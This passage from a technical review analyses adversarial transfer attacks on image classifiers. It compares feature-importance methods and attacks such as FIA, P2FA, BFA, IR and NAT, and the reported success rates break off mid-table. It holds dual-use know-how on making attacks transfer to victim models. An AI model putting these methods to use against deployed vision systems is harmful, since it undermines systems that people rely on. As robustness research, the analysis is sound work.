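The limits of additive scores for models with interactions are the subject of a theorem by You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*. They measure how badly a set of scores predicts the effect of deleting features, summed over every set that one could delete:

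$$\sum_{S \subseteq N} \Big|\, v(N) - v(N \setminus S) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i \,\Big|$$

They apply this to the product of all $d$ features, with every feature equal to 1. They call these features "correlated", meaning that the model multiplies them together, whether or not they are statistically correlated in the data. Deleting one or more features lowers the output from 1 to 0. With two features, correct scores would have to satisfy $\phi_1 = 1$, $\phi_2 = 1$ and $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 1$, which is impossible. The smallest total error is 1, and the scores (½, ½), (1, 0) and (1, 1) all achieve it.

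For larger products, You and colleagues proved a lower bound on the total error, which a standard optimisation program can compute. They ran the program for 2 to 20 features and conjectured from the results that the bound grows exponentially. For this function, one can also work out the minimum by hand. The features are interchangeable, so equal scores are among the best choices, and when $d$ is even, a score of $2/d$ each gives the minimum:

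$$\binom{d}{d/2} - 1$$

This does grow exponentially, but so does the number of sets:

| Features | Sets | Smallest total error | Average error per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 251 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 184,755 | 0.18 |

You et al. conclude that models which give each feature a separate contribution are fundamentally incapable of modelling high-dimensional data. The average errors don't support such a strong claim. The total error grows because it is summed over more sets of features, but the best additive score has a slightly smaller average error for 20 multiplied features than for two.

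The result also depends on whether one deletes or inserts features. When one adds features to the reference, the same product stays at 0 until the last one is added, so scoring every feature 0 is wrong only for the full set. For a model in which any one feature is enough, additive scores instead work well for deletions and badly for insertions. You et al. prove a similar bound on insertions for a sum of two overlapping products, but the average error is tiny. With 18 features, scoring every feature 0 gives a total error of 128 over 262,144 sets.

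An attack starts from a complete photograph and weakens its existing content, so it is closer to deletion. For deletions, the theorem proves that no additive score can fully describe a product, but it does not establish how much real classifiers resemble products.

### Scores for groups

You et al. propose scoring groups of features instead, where the groups may overlap. Deleting a feature removes the whole contribution of every group that contains it. They prove that a polynomial with $m$ terms needs at most $m$ groups to predict the effect of every deletion and insertion without error.

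The dog classifiers are polynomials, so this works for them. The model that needs both features has one group, $\{x_1, x_2\}$, with a score of 1. The model that needs only one of them has three groups, with scores of 1 for $\{x_1\}$, 1 for $\{x_2\}$ and −1 for $\{x_1, x_2\}$. In this second model, deleting $x_1$ removes contributions of 1 and −1, for a loss of 0, and deleting both features removes all three contributions, for a loss of 1. Adding the group $\{x_3\}$ with a score of 0.4 gives the right answer for every removal in the three-feature example.

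The theorem guarantees that suitable groups exist but not that anyone can find them, and an exact description of $d$ features may need as many as $2^d - 1$ groups. In practice, Sum-of-Parts learns up to 20 groups, each containing 20% of the patches in an image. It runs an existing classifier on each group separately and takes a weighted sum of the results. On ImageNet photographs, its error rate was 26.7%, lower than those of the 14 alternatives that You and colleagues tested but much higher than the original classifier's 9.7%. The group scores describe this new model exactly, but not the original classifier, which an attacker would use as a surrogate.

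Archipelago, the method that Tsang and his co-authors proposed, leaves the classifier as it is:

1. For every pair of features, compute the interaction twice, once with all other features at their actual values and once with all of them at their reference values. Scale both results by how far the two features are from their reference values, square them and take the average.
2. Merge the interacting pairs that have a feature in common, so that every feature belongs to exactly one group.
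3. Score each group by switching it on alone:

$$\phi(S) = v(S) - v(\emptyset)$$

For the three-feature classifier, this gives $\{x_1, x_2\}$ a score of 1.0 and $\{x_3\}$ a score of 0.4. These add up to the full output and identify the best pair to remove. But Archipelago's results don't show whether a model needs both features or either one. In both cases it finds a single group, $\{x_1, x_2\}$, with a score of 1, and squaring the interactions removes the difference between +1 and −1. An attacker would learn the score of the whole group but not how many of its features to damage.

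Merging could also be a problem in a large network. If every neuron interacts at least slightly with every other, the whole layer becomes one group, whose score is just the total output. A user would have to choose a threshold below which to ignore interactions. Archipelago also assumes that no higher-order interaction depends on having some features at their actual values and others at their reference values. Tsang et al. consider such interactions unlikely because reference values are supposed to carry no meaning. That is reasonable for a blank word in a sentence, but less so for a black patch in a photograph.

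### Scores for interactions

Another option is to keep a score for each feature and add one for each interaction. Faith-Shap does this by building on another property of Shapley values, which is that they are the best additive fit to the model in a particular sense. They minimise

$$\sum_{S} \mu(S)\Big(v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i\Big)^2$$

over the sets that contain some but not all features, while matching the total exactly. The weight $\mu(S)$ depends only on the size of the set:

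$$\mu(S) \propto \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

Sets that contain only one feature, or all but one, get the most weight. Faith-Shap solves the same problem with extra terms for pairs, or for larger sets up to a chosen size. With terms for pairs, it describes both dog classifiers exactly. When the classifier needs both features, each feature scores 0 and the pair scores 1. When either feature is enough, each feature scores 1 and the pair scores −1.

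Interaction scores are harder to define than this example suggests. Four properties were enough to single out the Shapley value when each feature had one score. Tsai and his co-authors explain that natural extensions of these properties to interactions allow many possible indices, so each proposed index needs a further assumption.

They compare several indices for a task that 11 people can share. One person alone achieves nothing. A larger team earns 1 for each member, minus 0.1 for each pair of members, because pairs sometimes fail to cooperate. The indices give these scores:

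| Index | Score for each person | Score for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.51 | −0.113 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 |

The indices disagree even about whether a pair's interaction is positive or negative. None of them contains an arithmetical mistake, but each averages the same numbers differently. Two people have an interaction of +1.9 if nobody else is present, −1.1 if one other person is present and −0.1 in larger teams. Tsai et al. prefer Faith-Shap because its scores predict the payoff well for every team size except one. That is a good reason to use it for predicting payoffs, but an attacker who starts from a complete photograph might prefer an index that gives more weight to sets with few features missing.

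The other obstacle is the amount of computation. In general, exact Faith-Shap scores require evaluating the model on every possible set of features. Tsai and his co-authors reduced the number of evaluations by sampling. For reviews of 15 words, Faith-Shap needed about 890 evaluations to reach a given accuracy, compared with about 2,780 for Shapley-Taylor and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index. But a layer of 200,000 neurons has about 20 billion pairs, while FIA computes all its weights from 30 gradients. Scoring whole channels would be more feasible, since the third stage of ResNet-50 has 1,024 channels and so about 524,000 pairs.

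### Smallest sufficient sets

Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, replace scores with the smallest set of features that guarantees the model's label, however the other features vary within an allowed range. Suppose the dog classifiers answer "dog" when their output is at least ½, and any feature outside the set may fall to 0. The smallest sufficient set then contains both features for the model that needs both, but only one for the model that needs either, so it distinguishes the two models, which the Shapley values don't.

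They study networks that add up separate components, each of which depends on a few features:

$$F(x) = b + \sum_{T} f_T(x_T)$$

If every component has only one feature, the model is additive. Earlier work had shown that the number of queries needed to find the smallest sufficient set for such a model grows only linearly with the model's size, where each query asks a verification program to prove that the label can't change. Refaeli and colleagues proved that interactions remove this advantage. Even if no component has more than some fixed number of features, the problem becomes as hard as for general networks, and under standard assumptions no polynomial number of queries is enough in the worst case. They proved this for some fixed number, not specifically for pairs.

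They also found two ways around this result. One applies when the features fall into small groups that don't interact, so a program can analyse each group separately. The other uses a stricter definition of sufficiency, in which a feature shared by several components may take a different value in each. A set that passes the stricter test also passes the ordinary one, but it may be larger than necessary.

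Both methods were tested on nine tabular datasets against two simpler methods that discard features one at a time. The method for small groups found smaller sets than the simpler methods on all nine. On HELOC, a credit dataset, it needed 21.1% of the features on average, compared with 55.2% and 62.3% for the simpler methods. The method using the stricter definition found the smallest sets on only four datasets, but it was usually much faster.

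These results support the idea that interactions make exact explanations hard to compute. They don't give an attacker a usable replacement for importance weights, because the networks are built from components that a user can inspect separately, and an ordinary image classifier isn't. Even with this structure, models for a bicycle-hire dataset were much harder to solve with the method for small groups when their components had up to four features.

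### The narrower question that additive scores answer

One can defend additive scores as correct measures of narrower quantities. A Shapley value of ½ means that adding the feature changes the output by ½ on average over all orders in which the features can be added. It is also a coefficient in the best additive fit under a known set of weights. A gradient describes how the output responds to a tiny change in one feature. Neither score is guaranteed to predict the effect of removing two features together.

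Bilodeau and colleagues draw a similar practical lesson, which is to define the task first and then choose a method that addresses it directly. An attacker's task is to lower the true class's score by changing many features at once, usually without removing any of them completely. How well an additive score serves this purpose depends on how large the changes are. The table shows what happens when an attacker lowers both features of the dog classifiers from 1 by the same amount, and compares the actual loss with the sum that the gradients at (1, 1) predict:

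| Both features fall by | Both needed: predicted | Both needed: actual | Either suffices: predicted | Either suffices: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The error is the size of the interaction multiplied by both changes, so it is 0.01 when both features fall by 0.1, and 1 when both disappear. The defence works well for small changes to two features, but it is weaker with many features because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of features, and many small interactions can add up to a large one.

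When either feature alone is enough, the output is saturated at the photograph, so the gradient is near zero and doesn't show an attacker which features to lower. Shapley values and integrated gradients overestimate the effect of a small change, but an attacker who follows them will correctly lower both features. An attacker who can make large enough changes may therefore do better with these scores than with the gradient.

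## Linear attack objectives, interactions and outdated weights

FIA's loss has no term for features that matter jointly, and its weights can go out of date as the attack proceeds. Interaction between features contributes to both problems, but most proposed remedies only update the weights.

### One direction in feature space

Wang, Guo and colleagues keep the weights $\Delta$ in FIA's loss, $\sum_j \Delta_j f_j(x^{adv})$, fixed throughout the attack. The gradient of the loss with respect to neuron $j$ is therefore $\Delta_j$, however many steps the attack has taken. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the pixels is

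$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = R(x^{adv})^{\top} \Delta$$

where $R$ is a matrix that contains the slope of every neuron with respect to every pixel. $R$ changes along with the image, so the attack may brighten a pixel at one step and darken it at the next. But it always tries to push the feature map in the same direction.

Because the weights are fixed in advance, lowering a neuron with a weight of 0.8 by 1 counts as much in the loss as lowering a neuron with a weight of 0.4 by 2, even if the first neuron has stopped affecting the class score. The loss can therefore keep falling while the score stays the same. RPA, NAA and DANAA also fix their weights in advance, so they have the same problem. MI-FGSM on the ordinary loss doesn't, because its gradients reflect the surrogate's current response to each neuron.

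### How weights become outdated

Let $g$ be the gradient of the class score with respect to the clean feature map, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives. After a small change $u$ to the feature map, the gradient is approximately

$$g + Hu$$

The entry $H_{ij}$ gives the effect of a change in neuron $i$ on the slope for neuron $j$, so it measures their interaction locally. The diagonal entries describe how a single neuron's own effect levels off or grows. If every entry is zero, the weights never become outdated. In networks that replace negative sums with zero, slopes change in jumps, but a large enough change to the features still alters them.

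Take the classifier that recognises a dog by either its ears ($x_1$) or its muzzle ($x_2$), with a score of $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$. In this photograph, something partly hides the muzzle, so the features are (1, 0.6). The gradient is $(1 - x_2,\ 1 - x_1)$. Suppose that at each step the attacker lowers the feature with the highest weight by up to 0.5:

| Step | Fixed weights | Features | Score | Updated weights | Features | Score |
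|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | (1, 0.6) | 1.0 | – | (1, 0.6) | 1.0 |
| 1 | (0.4, 0) | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0.4, 0) | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (0.4, 0) | (0, 0.6) | 0.6 | (0.4, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.55 |
| 3 | (0.4, 0) | (0, 0.6) | 0.6 | (0.9, 0.5) | (0, 0.1) | 0.1 |

With fixed weights, the attack removes the ears and then gets stuck, because the classifier now depends entirely on the muzzle, which had no weight in the clean photograph. If the weights are updated during the attack, the muzzle gains weight as it becomes important, and the attack lowers it too.

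Recomputing the gradients doesn't always help. If the muzzle is fully visible, both gradients start at zero and stay there until something else, such as masking, disturbs one of the features.

Outdated weights may not be the main limit on transfer. If an attacker recomputed the raw gradient at every step and used it as the weights, the feature-level attack would become an ordinary attack on the output. Such attacks always use current gradients, yet they usually transfer less well than FIA. In the FMAA experiments, mixing in older gradients also worked better than using only the current ones.

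### Changing the features before the pixels

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim about linear losses in *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)*. They argue that existing feature-level attacks take many pixel steps but are essentially equivalent to changing the features in one step along the direction of importance.

The geometry is simple if we imagine that the attacker can set the feature map directly and may move it by at most a distance $r$. The lowest possible FIA loss is then at

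$$f^{*} = f_k(x) - r\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|_2}$$

Ten moves of length $r/10$ end at the same point as one move of length $r$, because they all go in the same direction.

Real attackers can't move the feature map so freely, because a layer may have more neurons than the photograph has values to adjust, and the budget limits each adjustment. A change to the pixels may therefore move the features in a direction quite different from $-\Delta$. If $R$ stayed constant, the pixel gradient would have the same signs at every step, and ten steps of MI-FGSM on the FIA loss would produce the same image as one step of FGSM. In a deep network $R$ does change, so the extra steps can lower the same weighted sum further. "One step" therefore describes the attack's objective better than its optimization. It also doesn't fit FMAA, which was published three years earlier and recomputes its weights at every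 step.

P2FA changes the feature map directly several times, using importance to choose the direction. It then inverts the result by finding pixels that produce approximately those features. Several changes in one fixed direction would add up to a single longer change, so making several can improve on a single step only if the attacker re-estimates importance between them. In the dog example, re-estimating importance corresponds to updating the weights, which leads to the features (0, 0.1).

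Working in feature space lets the attacker follow the model's changing response without finding a new image each time. But there may be no image within the perturbation budget that has the desired features. The inversion can then only approximate them, and when features interact, a close approximation may not be enough. If the inversion reduces the muzzle but can't remove the ears, the features are (1, 0.1) and the dog score is back at 1.0.

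Liu and colleagues report that P2FA transfers better than the best earlier attacks. The most informative independent comparison is with an attack that takes its weights from partly altered images.

### Weights from partly altered images

That attack is the Blackbox Feature-driven Attack (BFA), from *Improving the transferability of adversarial examples through black-box feature attacks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). As Wang, Ge and colleagues describe it, BFA computes its weights from the intermediate images of an ordinary iterative attack on the surrogate. It aims to suppress features specific to the surrogate ("white-box" features) and strengthen the role of features that other models are more likely to use ("black-box" features). It also changes FIA's loss to treat positive and negative factors separately.

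Intermediate images may be useful because an ordinary attack first damages the features the surrogate relies on most. Gradients from later images then show which features the surrogate uses instead. In the dog example, the three sets of updated weights average to (0.57, 0.33). The muzzle now has a clearly positive weight, so even an attack that keeps these averages fixed would lower both features.

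However, the average is still an additive score. It implies a loss of 0.33 × 0.6, or 0.2, from removing the muzzle alone, when the actual loss is zero because the ears are still there. It also implies a loss of 0.77 from removing both features, when the actual loss is 1.0.

Separating positive and negative factors doesn't necessarily make a loss less additive either. If the attacker multiplies all positive weights by one constant and all negative weights by another, the result is only a new set of fixed weights. When Zhang and his co-authors tried this kind of adjustment in NAA, the attack succeeded most often when both groups counted equally. This result may not apply to BFA, which uses different weights, but it gives some reason to think that the intermediate images matter more than the separation.

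*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov et al., 2026) ran both attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using the public implementations and recommended settings. The averages below cover eight victim models and leave out the surrogate, which the paper's own averages include. All figures are success rates in percent.

| Surrogate | P2FA, average | BFA, average | P2FA on ViT | BFA on ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
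| ResNet-50 | 81.3 | 82.2 | 39.4 | 49.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 57.7 | 66.6 |
| VGG-16 | 63.5 | 76.2 | 15.2 | 30.4 |

Shaar and colleagues list a higher average success rate for P2FA than for BFA with ResNet-50 as the surrogate (83.4% versus 82.7%), but the individual rates they report for BFA average 83.9%. With ResNet-152, P2FA was better on all four convolutional victims. BFA was better on all eight victims with VGG-16, and on ViT with every surrogate.

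We would expect P2FA to have a more consistent advantage if the main weakness of earlier attacks were that they take only one step in feature space. But the two attacks differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of repeated feature changes. A cleaner test would compare P2FA with a version that estimates importance only once but changes the features by the same total amount.

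### Interactions between perturbed pixels

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) deals explicitly with interactions between parts of the perturbation, rather than between features of the photograph. Each value the attack adds to the image is a perturbation unit. For a set $S$ of these units, let $v(S)$ be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the true class when the attacker applies only the units in $S$. A positive $v(S)$ means the surrogate misclassifies the image.

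Interaction again means the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, but each effect is now a Shapley value. Suppose the clean photograph has a margin of −5, either of two units alone raises it to −4, and both together raise it to +1. Their separate effects sum to 2 and their joint effect is 6, so their interaction is 4.

Computing this for every pair would be far too expensive. But Wang, Ren and colleagues proved that the average over all pairs of $n$ units is

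$$\mathbb{E}_{i,j}[I_{ij}] = \frac{1}{n-1}\,\mathbb{E}_i\Big[v(\Omega) - v(\Omega \setminus \{i\}) - v(\{i\}) + v(\emptyset)\Big]$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of all units. The expression in brackets compares what unit $i$ adds to an otherwise complete perturbation with what it adds to the clean photograph. If units tend to reinforce each other, they add more when they come last.

Their theory starts with a proof that taking several gradient steps produces a larger average interaction than taking one step of roughly the same total size. Let $g$ and $H$ now be the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. After a first step of $\alpha g$, the next gradient is approximately $g + \alpha Hg$. The extra term favours changes that work well with those the attack has already made.

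They combined this with earlier evidence that attacks with many steps overfit to the surrogate, and proposed that perturbations with larger interactions transfer less well. The idea is that a joint effect depends on how the surrogate combines two changes, and another model may combine them differently.

This is in tension with the remedies for outdated weights. The correction $\alpha Hg$ has the same form as $Hu$, the correction that keeps feature weights current. An attack that follows the surrogate's changing response more closely may therefore become more dependent on that surrogate. This could partly explain why FMAA works best when it includes some outdated gradients, though Wang, Ren and colleagues' result concerns pixels and doesn't directly apply to neuron weights.

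### How strong the evidence for the correlation is

To test the hypothesis, Wang, Ren and colleagues altered images using two ResNets and two DenseNets, then tested each ResNet's images on the DenseNets and each DenseNet's images on the ResNets. They varied how strongly the attack penalised large perturbations and how it measured their size, but stopped every attack when the perturbation reached the same overall size. For each setting, they averaged the interaction on the surrogate and the change in the victim's margin over all test images. The two averages were negatively correlated.

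This is a correlation between settings of one attack, so it doesn't show that interactions explain differences between attacks or images. Changing the size penalty can also change how the perturbation spreads over the image, which might affect both interactions and transfer.

They also proved that two existing methods produce smaller interactions than the plain iterative attack. One is the variance-reduced attack, which averages gradients over copies with random noise. The other is a modified momentum attack that uses the plain average of all gradients so far, without MI-FGSM's normalisation. These proofs concern interactions on the surrogate, and only experiments support the link from lower interactions to better transfer.

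### Penalising interactions

The more direct test is to lower interactions deliberately. The interaction-reduced attack (IR) maximises

$$J(x + \delta,\, y) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{i,j}[I_{ij}(\delta)]$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Doing this for single pixels would still be too slow, so IR divides the image into a grid of 16 by 16 cells and treats each cell as one unit. With 256 cells, the formula needs 514 evaluations of the surrogate. With 150,528 separate values, it would need more than 300,000.

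Wang, Ren and colleagues used a budget of 16/255 and 100 steps, and chose the best step for each attack by a form of cross-validation. These are the average success rates over the seven ordinary victims they tested, in percent:

| Attack | ResNet-34 as surrogate | DenseNet-121 as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative baseline | 43.7 | 52.8 |
| Momentum | 55.5 | 64.5 |
| IR | 68.8 | 74.0 |
| Variance-reduced | 70.2 | 82.6 |
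| Skip gradient | 74.1 | 77.2 |
| Skip gradient with IR | 78.6 | 85.3 |
| All four methods combined | 84.0 | 92.6 |

The skip gradient method gives more weight to gradients that pass through the shortcut connections of a ResNet or DenseNet. IR clearly improved on the baseline, and its success rate rose with $\lambda$. IR also helped against defended victims. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate, the success rate against one adversarially trained version of Inception-v3 rose from 9.8% to 29.8%. But averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input did at least as well as penalising interactions directly.

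The improvement may depend on the set-up. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, which uses ten steps and a ResNet-50 surrogate, IR scored 59.4% on VGG-16, barely above MI-FGSM at 57.9%.

It is also unclear whether IR works by preventing overfitting. When Wang, Ren and colleagues dropped the classification loss and minimised only the interactions, the perturbations still transferred moderately well, and better than random noise. They suggest that these perturbations damage patterns the network uses to classify the image. A simpler explanation is that the penalty already favours perturbations that still do damage when only part of them is applied, because the attack can lower the average interaction by raising $v(\{i\})$ and $v(\Omega \setminus \{i\})$, the margins when it perturbs only cell $i$ or every cell except $i$. Such perturbations may transfer because they still work when a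 victim model is insensitive to some of their parts, which is a somewhat different reason from having low interactions.

### Perturbation interactions and feature interactions

Interactions between features of the clean image are easy to confuse with interactions within a perturbation because both use the same arithmetic. The first kind compares a feature's actual value with a reference such as black and measures support for a class. The second compares an altered pixel with the same pixel in the photograph and measures the damage the perturbation does.

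The dog classifiers show how much the results can differ. Both features are 1 in the photograph, each part of the perturbation weakens one of them, and damage is the fall in the dog score.

| Model | Feature interaction | Perturbation interaction if both features fall by 0.1 | Perturbation interaction if both features fall to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | +1 | −0.01 | −1 |
| Either suffices | −1 | +0.01 | +1 |

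The sign is reversed because removing the second feature causes no further damage when the classifier needs both features, but causes all of the damage when either feature is enough.

The reversed sign suggests a possible drawback of IR. It penalises removing both ears and muzzle when either is enough for the surrogate to classify the image correctly, but an attacker needs to remove both if the victim also has a backup feature. The classification loss still favours removing both, so the result depends on $\lambda$. Penalising positive interactions makes sense if other models combine the changes differently, but not if they share the surrogate's backup features.

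### What would address additivity

FMAA, BFA and P2FA all guide the attack with one importance weight per neuron. They change where or when the attacker estimates these weights, but the score remains additive. The new weights do include some information about interactions, because the old and new gradients differ by approximately $Hu$. They reflect how past changes affected each neuron's importance, but still treat the next changes as independent.

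A loss that addressed additivity directly would include the missing term. To second order, a change $u$ in the features changes the class score by

$$g \cdot u + \tfrac{1}{2}\, u^{\top} H u$$

FIA's loss corresponds to the first part, with averaged gradients in place of $g$. For the ears and muzzle at (1, 1), $g$ is zero and both off-diagonal entries of $H$ are −1. If both features are lowered by 1, the approximation correctly predicts a change of −1, which no weighting based on the gradient at that point could do. An attacker could use the term with $H$ without storing all 20 billion pairs of neurons, because $Hu$ can be estimated from two gradients. But the approximation could be poor for large changes in a real network.

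IR has an explicit interaction term, but it measures interactions between parts of the perturbation and uses only their average. Large positive and negative interactions can cancel, so a low average doesn't mean the perturbation acts additively. IR also pushes the average below zero where possible, whereas an additive effect would require every interaction to be zero.

An attack whose loss included the correct feature interactions might still not transfer better. An ordinary attack on the output already uses every interaction between the surrogate's neurons, yet it tends to transfer less well than FIA. Adding interactions to the weights would describe the surrogate more accurately, but it would help against a victim only if the victim's features interact in similar ways.

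## Importance measured along a single dimension

"Single-dimensional importance" has no settled definition. Here it means importance measured along one axis of a model or an image while holding the other axes constant. For feature-level attacks, the axes that matter are layer, channel, position, frequency (how fine a pattern is), the size of the masked patches, and the direction in which the features change. FIA gives a separate weight to each channel and position, but only in one layer and with masks of one size.

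Measuring importance along a single dimension is a separate limit from additivity. FIA's weights are additive but vary along two axes. A table of interactions between every pair of channels would cover only one axis but would not be additive.

### A pattern that averages hide

Suppose that a feature map has two channels and two positions, and that its four neurons have these true importances:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Average |
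|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Channel 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | |

Channel 1 might respond to ears, which are at the top of the picture, and channel 2 to a muzzle, which is lower down. Importance averages 2 in each channel and at each position. The averages would be the same if all four neurons had an importance of 2, so the pattern can't be recovered even from all the averages together. Looking at one channel at a time doesn't help either, because position 1 matters most in channel 1 and position 2 matters most in channel 2.

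An attacker who can suppress two neurons and has the full table will remove a total importance of 8. With only the averages, the attacker has no reason to prefer any of the six possible pairs. One pair removes 8, four remove 4 and one removes nothing.

The averages fail because a neuron's importance in this example isn't the sum of a score for its channel and a score for its position. Additivity across neurons isn't the problem, since the example assumes that the neurons don't interact. A heat map such as Grad-CAM's scores only positions, and a ranking of filters scores only channels. FIA avoids this failure because it keeps all four numbers, but it could still miss a similar pattern across layers or patch sizes.

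### Layers

An attacker who uses FIA has to choose which layer to attack. Wang, Guo and colleagues tested different layers of Inception-v3 and VGG-16 and found that attacks on the middle layers transferred best. They argue that early layers don't capture what distinguishes the classes, and that late layers are too specific to the model. In a similar test of NAA by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, attacks on deep layers were the most successful on the surrogate itself, so an attacker who ranked layers by success on the surrogate would choose a poor layer for transfer.

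The best layer also depends on the victim and on the attack. In *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested an attack called SAFER on layers of Inception-v3. Success against adversarially trained victims began to decline past an early layer, Conv 4a, but success against both normally and adversarially trained victims fell steeply only past a much deeper layer, Mixed 6a. They chose Mixed 5b, the layer FIA uses, as a compromise. But an attack based on singular values, which has a different objective, transferred best from Mixed 6e, seven blocks deeper than Mixed 5b.

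One response is to attack several layers. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (2020) did this for targeted attacks. It extended a method that pushes one layer's features towards values typical of the target class, adding the model's output and further intermediate layers to the objective.

MFAA is a more recent feature-level attack that combines intermediate and deep layers. *SMP-Attack* (Yang, Liu and Ming, 2025) used it as a baseline and tested it on undefended and adversarially trained convolutional networks. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the average success rate was 78.1% for FIA and 79.6% for MFAA. The rates were 92.3% and 95.4% with VGG-19, and 58.7% and 66.4% with Inception-v3. These averages exclude the surrogate itself, which two of the paper's published averages include. MFAA's advantage is clear with Inception-v3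 but small with ResNet-50, and the two attacks may differ in more than the layers they use.

Yang and his co-authors' attack, SMP, uses layers one after the other, taking one step on a shallow layer and then nine on a middle layer. *SMP-Attack* compares this schedule with two others that use both layers, one that adds their losses and one that alternates between them. SMP's schedule transferred better than either. If a second layer helped only by supplying more information about importance, adding the losses should have worked about as well. The order seems to matter, so some of the gain probably comes from the sequence of changes the attack makes to the image.

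Among the staged schedules, a second shallow step lowered success, and so did steps on a deep layer, which Yang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. This seems to conflict with MFAA's results, since MFAA uses deep layers and still beat FIA with all three surrogates. How an attack combines layers may matter as much as which layers it includes.

Adding the shallow step also improved FIA, RPA and NAA, but it raised FIA's average time per image from 2.74 to 4.97 seconds, probably because each layer needs its own set of weights. The extra masked copies alone are unlikely to explain the improvement, because FIA was already gaining less from each additional copy.

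### Channels

A score for a whole layer can hide that an attack affects only a few of its channels. Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, found this in generative attacks, which train a network called a generator to turn any photograph into an adversarial one in a single pass. An earlier attack of this type, LTP, trains its generator to maximise the squared distance between the feature maps of the clean and altered images in one layer of VGG-16. LTP left about 424 of the layer's 512 channels (83%) largely unaffected. The eight most disrupted channels all responded to similar circular textures, and LTP added circular textures to images regardless of their content.

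The squared distance may encourage an attack to concentrate on a few channels, because moving one channel by 10 adds 100 to the objective, while moving ten channels by 1 each adds only 10. An attack that concentrates on circles, for example, will transfer well only to victim models that are sensitive to them.

NAT trains a separate generator for each channel. Nakka and Alahi call a channel a "neuron", so their "neuron attack" changes a channel's values at every position. The procedure is:

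1. Train 512 generators on 3.12% of the ImageNet training set, which takes about 15 minutes each. Each generator maximises the squared distance for its own channel only.
2. Test the generators on a held-out model, DenseNet-121, and keep the 40 that transfer best.
3. Train those 40 on the full training set.
4. Attack a victim with the image from the top-ranked generator. If the attacker can make more queries, try the other generators in order.

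NAT was tested on 41 ImageNet models with 5,000 photographs and a budget of 10. The table gives the average percentage of images whose predicted label changed. When an image is attacked several times, it counts as a success if any attempt changes the label.

| Victims | Best earlier attack, one attempt | NAT, one attempt | NAT, 10 attempts | NAT, 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional networks | 71.5 | 84.0 | 93.9 | 96.2 |
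| 7 transformers | 18.9 | 25.0 | 44.9 | 53.5 |
| 18 hybrid or efficient networks | 35.4 | 53.6 | 74.1 | 79.1 |

The results for one attempt are the most relevant to importance. They suggest that disrupting one well-chosen channel can transfer better than trying to disrupt the whole layer. The results for 10 and 40 attempts are less informative, because the earlier attacks had only one attempt each, and LTP might also have improved a lot with ten different generators.

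Nakka and Alahi also used DenseNet-121, one of the 41 victims, to choose NAT's channels. When they used VGG-16 alone, the success rate with 40 attempts fell by no more than two points for any group of victims. They don't report this test for a single attempt, where the ranking matters most because no later attempt can make up for a bad first choice.

One generator did best on 23 of the 41 victims, but it wasn't first in the ranking from DenseNet-121. The best generators for the other 18 were spread over many channels. So even a channel score based on actual transfer, which should be more reliable than a gradient, doesn't carry over perfectly from one victim to another.

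FIA wasn't among the baselines, so these results don't directly show a fault in it. Its signed weights might spread the damage differently from LTP, which gives all channels equal weight and ignores the direction of change. A histogram of the changes FIA makes to each channel would show whether it has the same problem.

### Coarse and fine detail

The discrete cosine transform represents an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to very fine. Low frequencies hold the overall layout and the large areas of light and dark, and high frequencies hold edges and texture. Luo and colleagues call the low-frequency information "semantic" and the high-frequency information "abstract". They argue that FIA, RPA and NAA mostly disturb semantic information when they compute their weights, although convolutional networks rely heavily on high frequencies.

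This description probably doesn't fit FIA, because setting isolated pixels to black creates sharp specks, which contain a lot of high-frequency noise. It fits NAA better, because dimming an image evenly scales all its frequencies by the same factor and adds no new detail.

To test their hypothesis, Luo and colleagues computed FIA-style weights from images with random noise added to a square at the high-frequency corner of the spectrum. The square had sides of 40, 140 or 240 in a spectrum of 299 by 299. Success on seven victim models rose with the size of the square. But the largest square covers about 64% of the spectrum, compared with 2% for the smallest, so the improvement may come from disturbing more of the image. A fairer test would add the same amount of noise to an equal number of low-frequency values.

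SAFER combines two transformations. BlockMix divides the photograph into a 5 by 5 grid and swaps each block, with a probability of 0.1, for one from a photograph of another category. Self-Mix then rotates a copy of the image's spectrum by a random angle of up to 45 degrees in either direction, adds 0.4 times this copy to the original spectrum and converts the result back into an image. SAFER averages gradients over 30 such images and uses the averages as weights in FIA's loss, so its scores cover more kinds of disturbance but are still additive.

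Luo and colleagues tested the two transformations separately with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. These are the average success rates on the seven other models in their table:

| Transformations used for the weights | Average success |
|---|---|
| None (plain MI-FGSM) | 27.0% |
| BlockMix | 48.6% |
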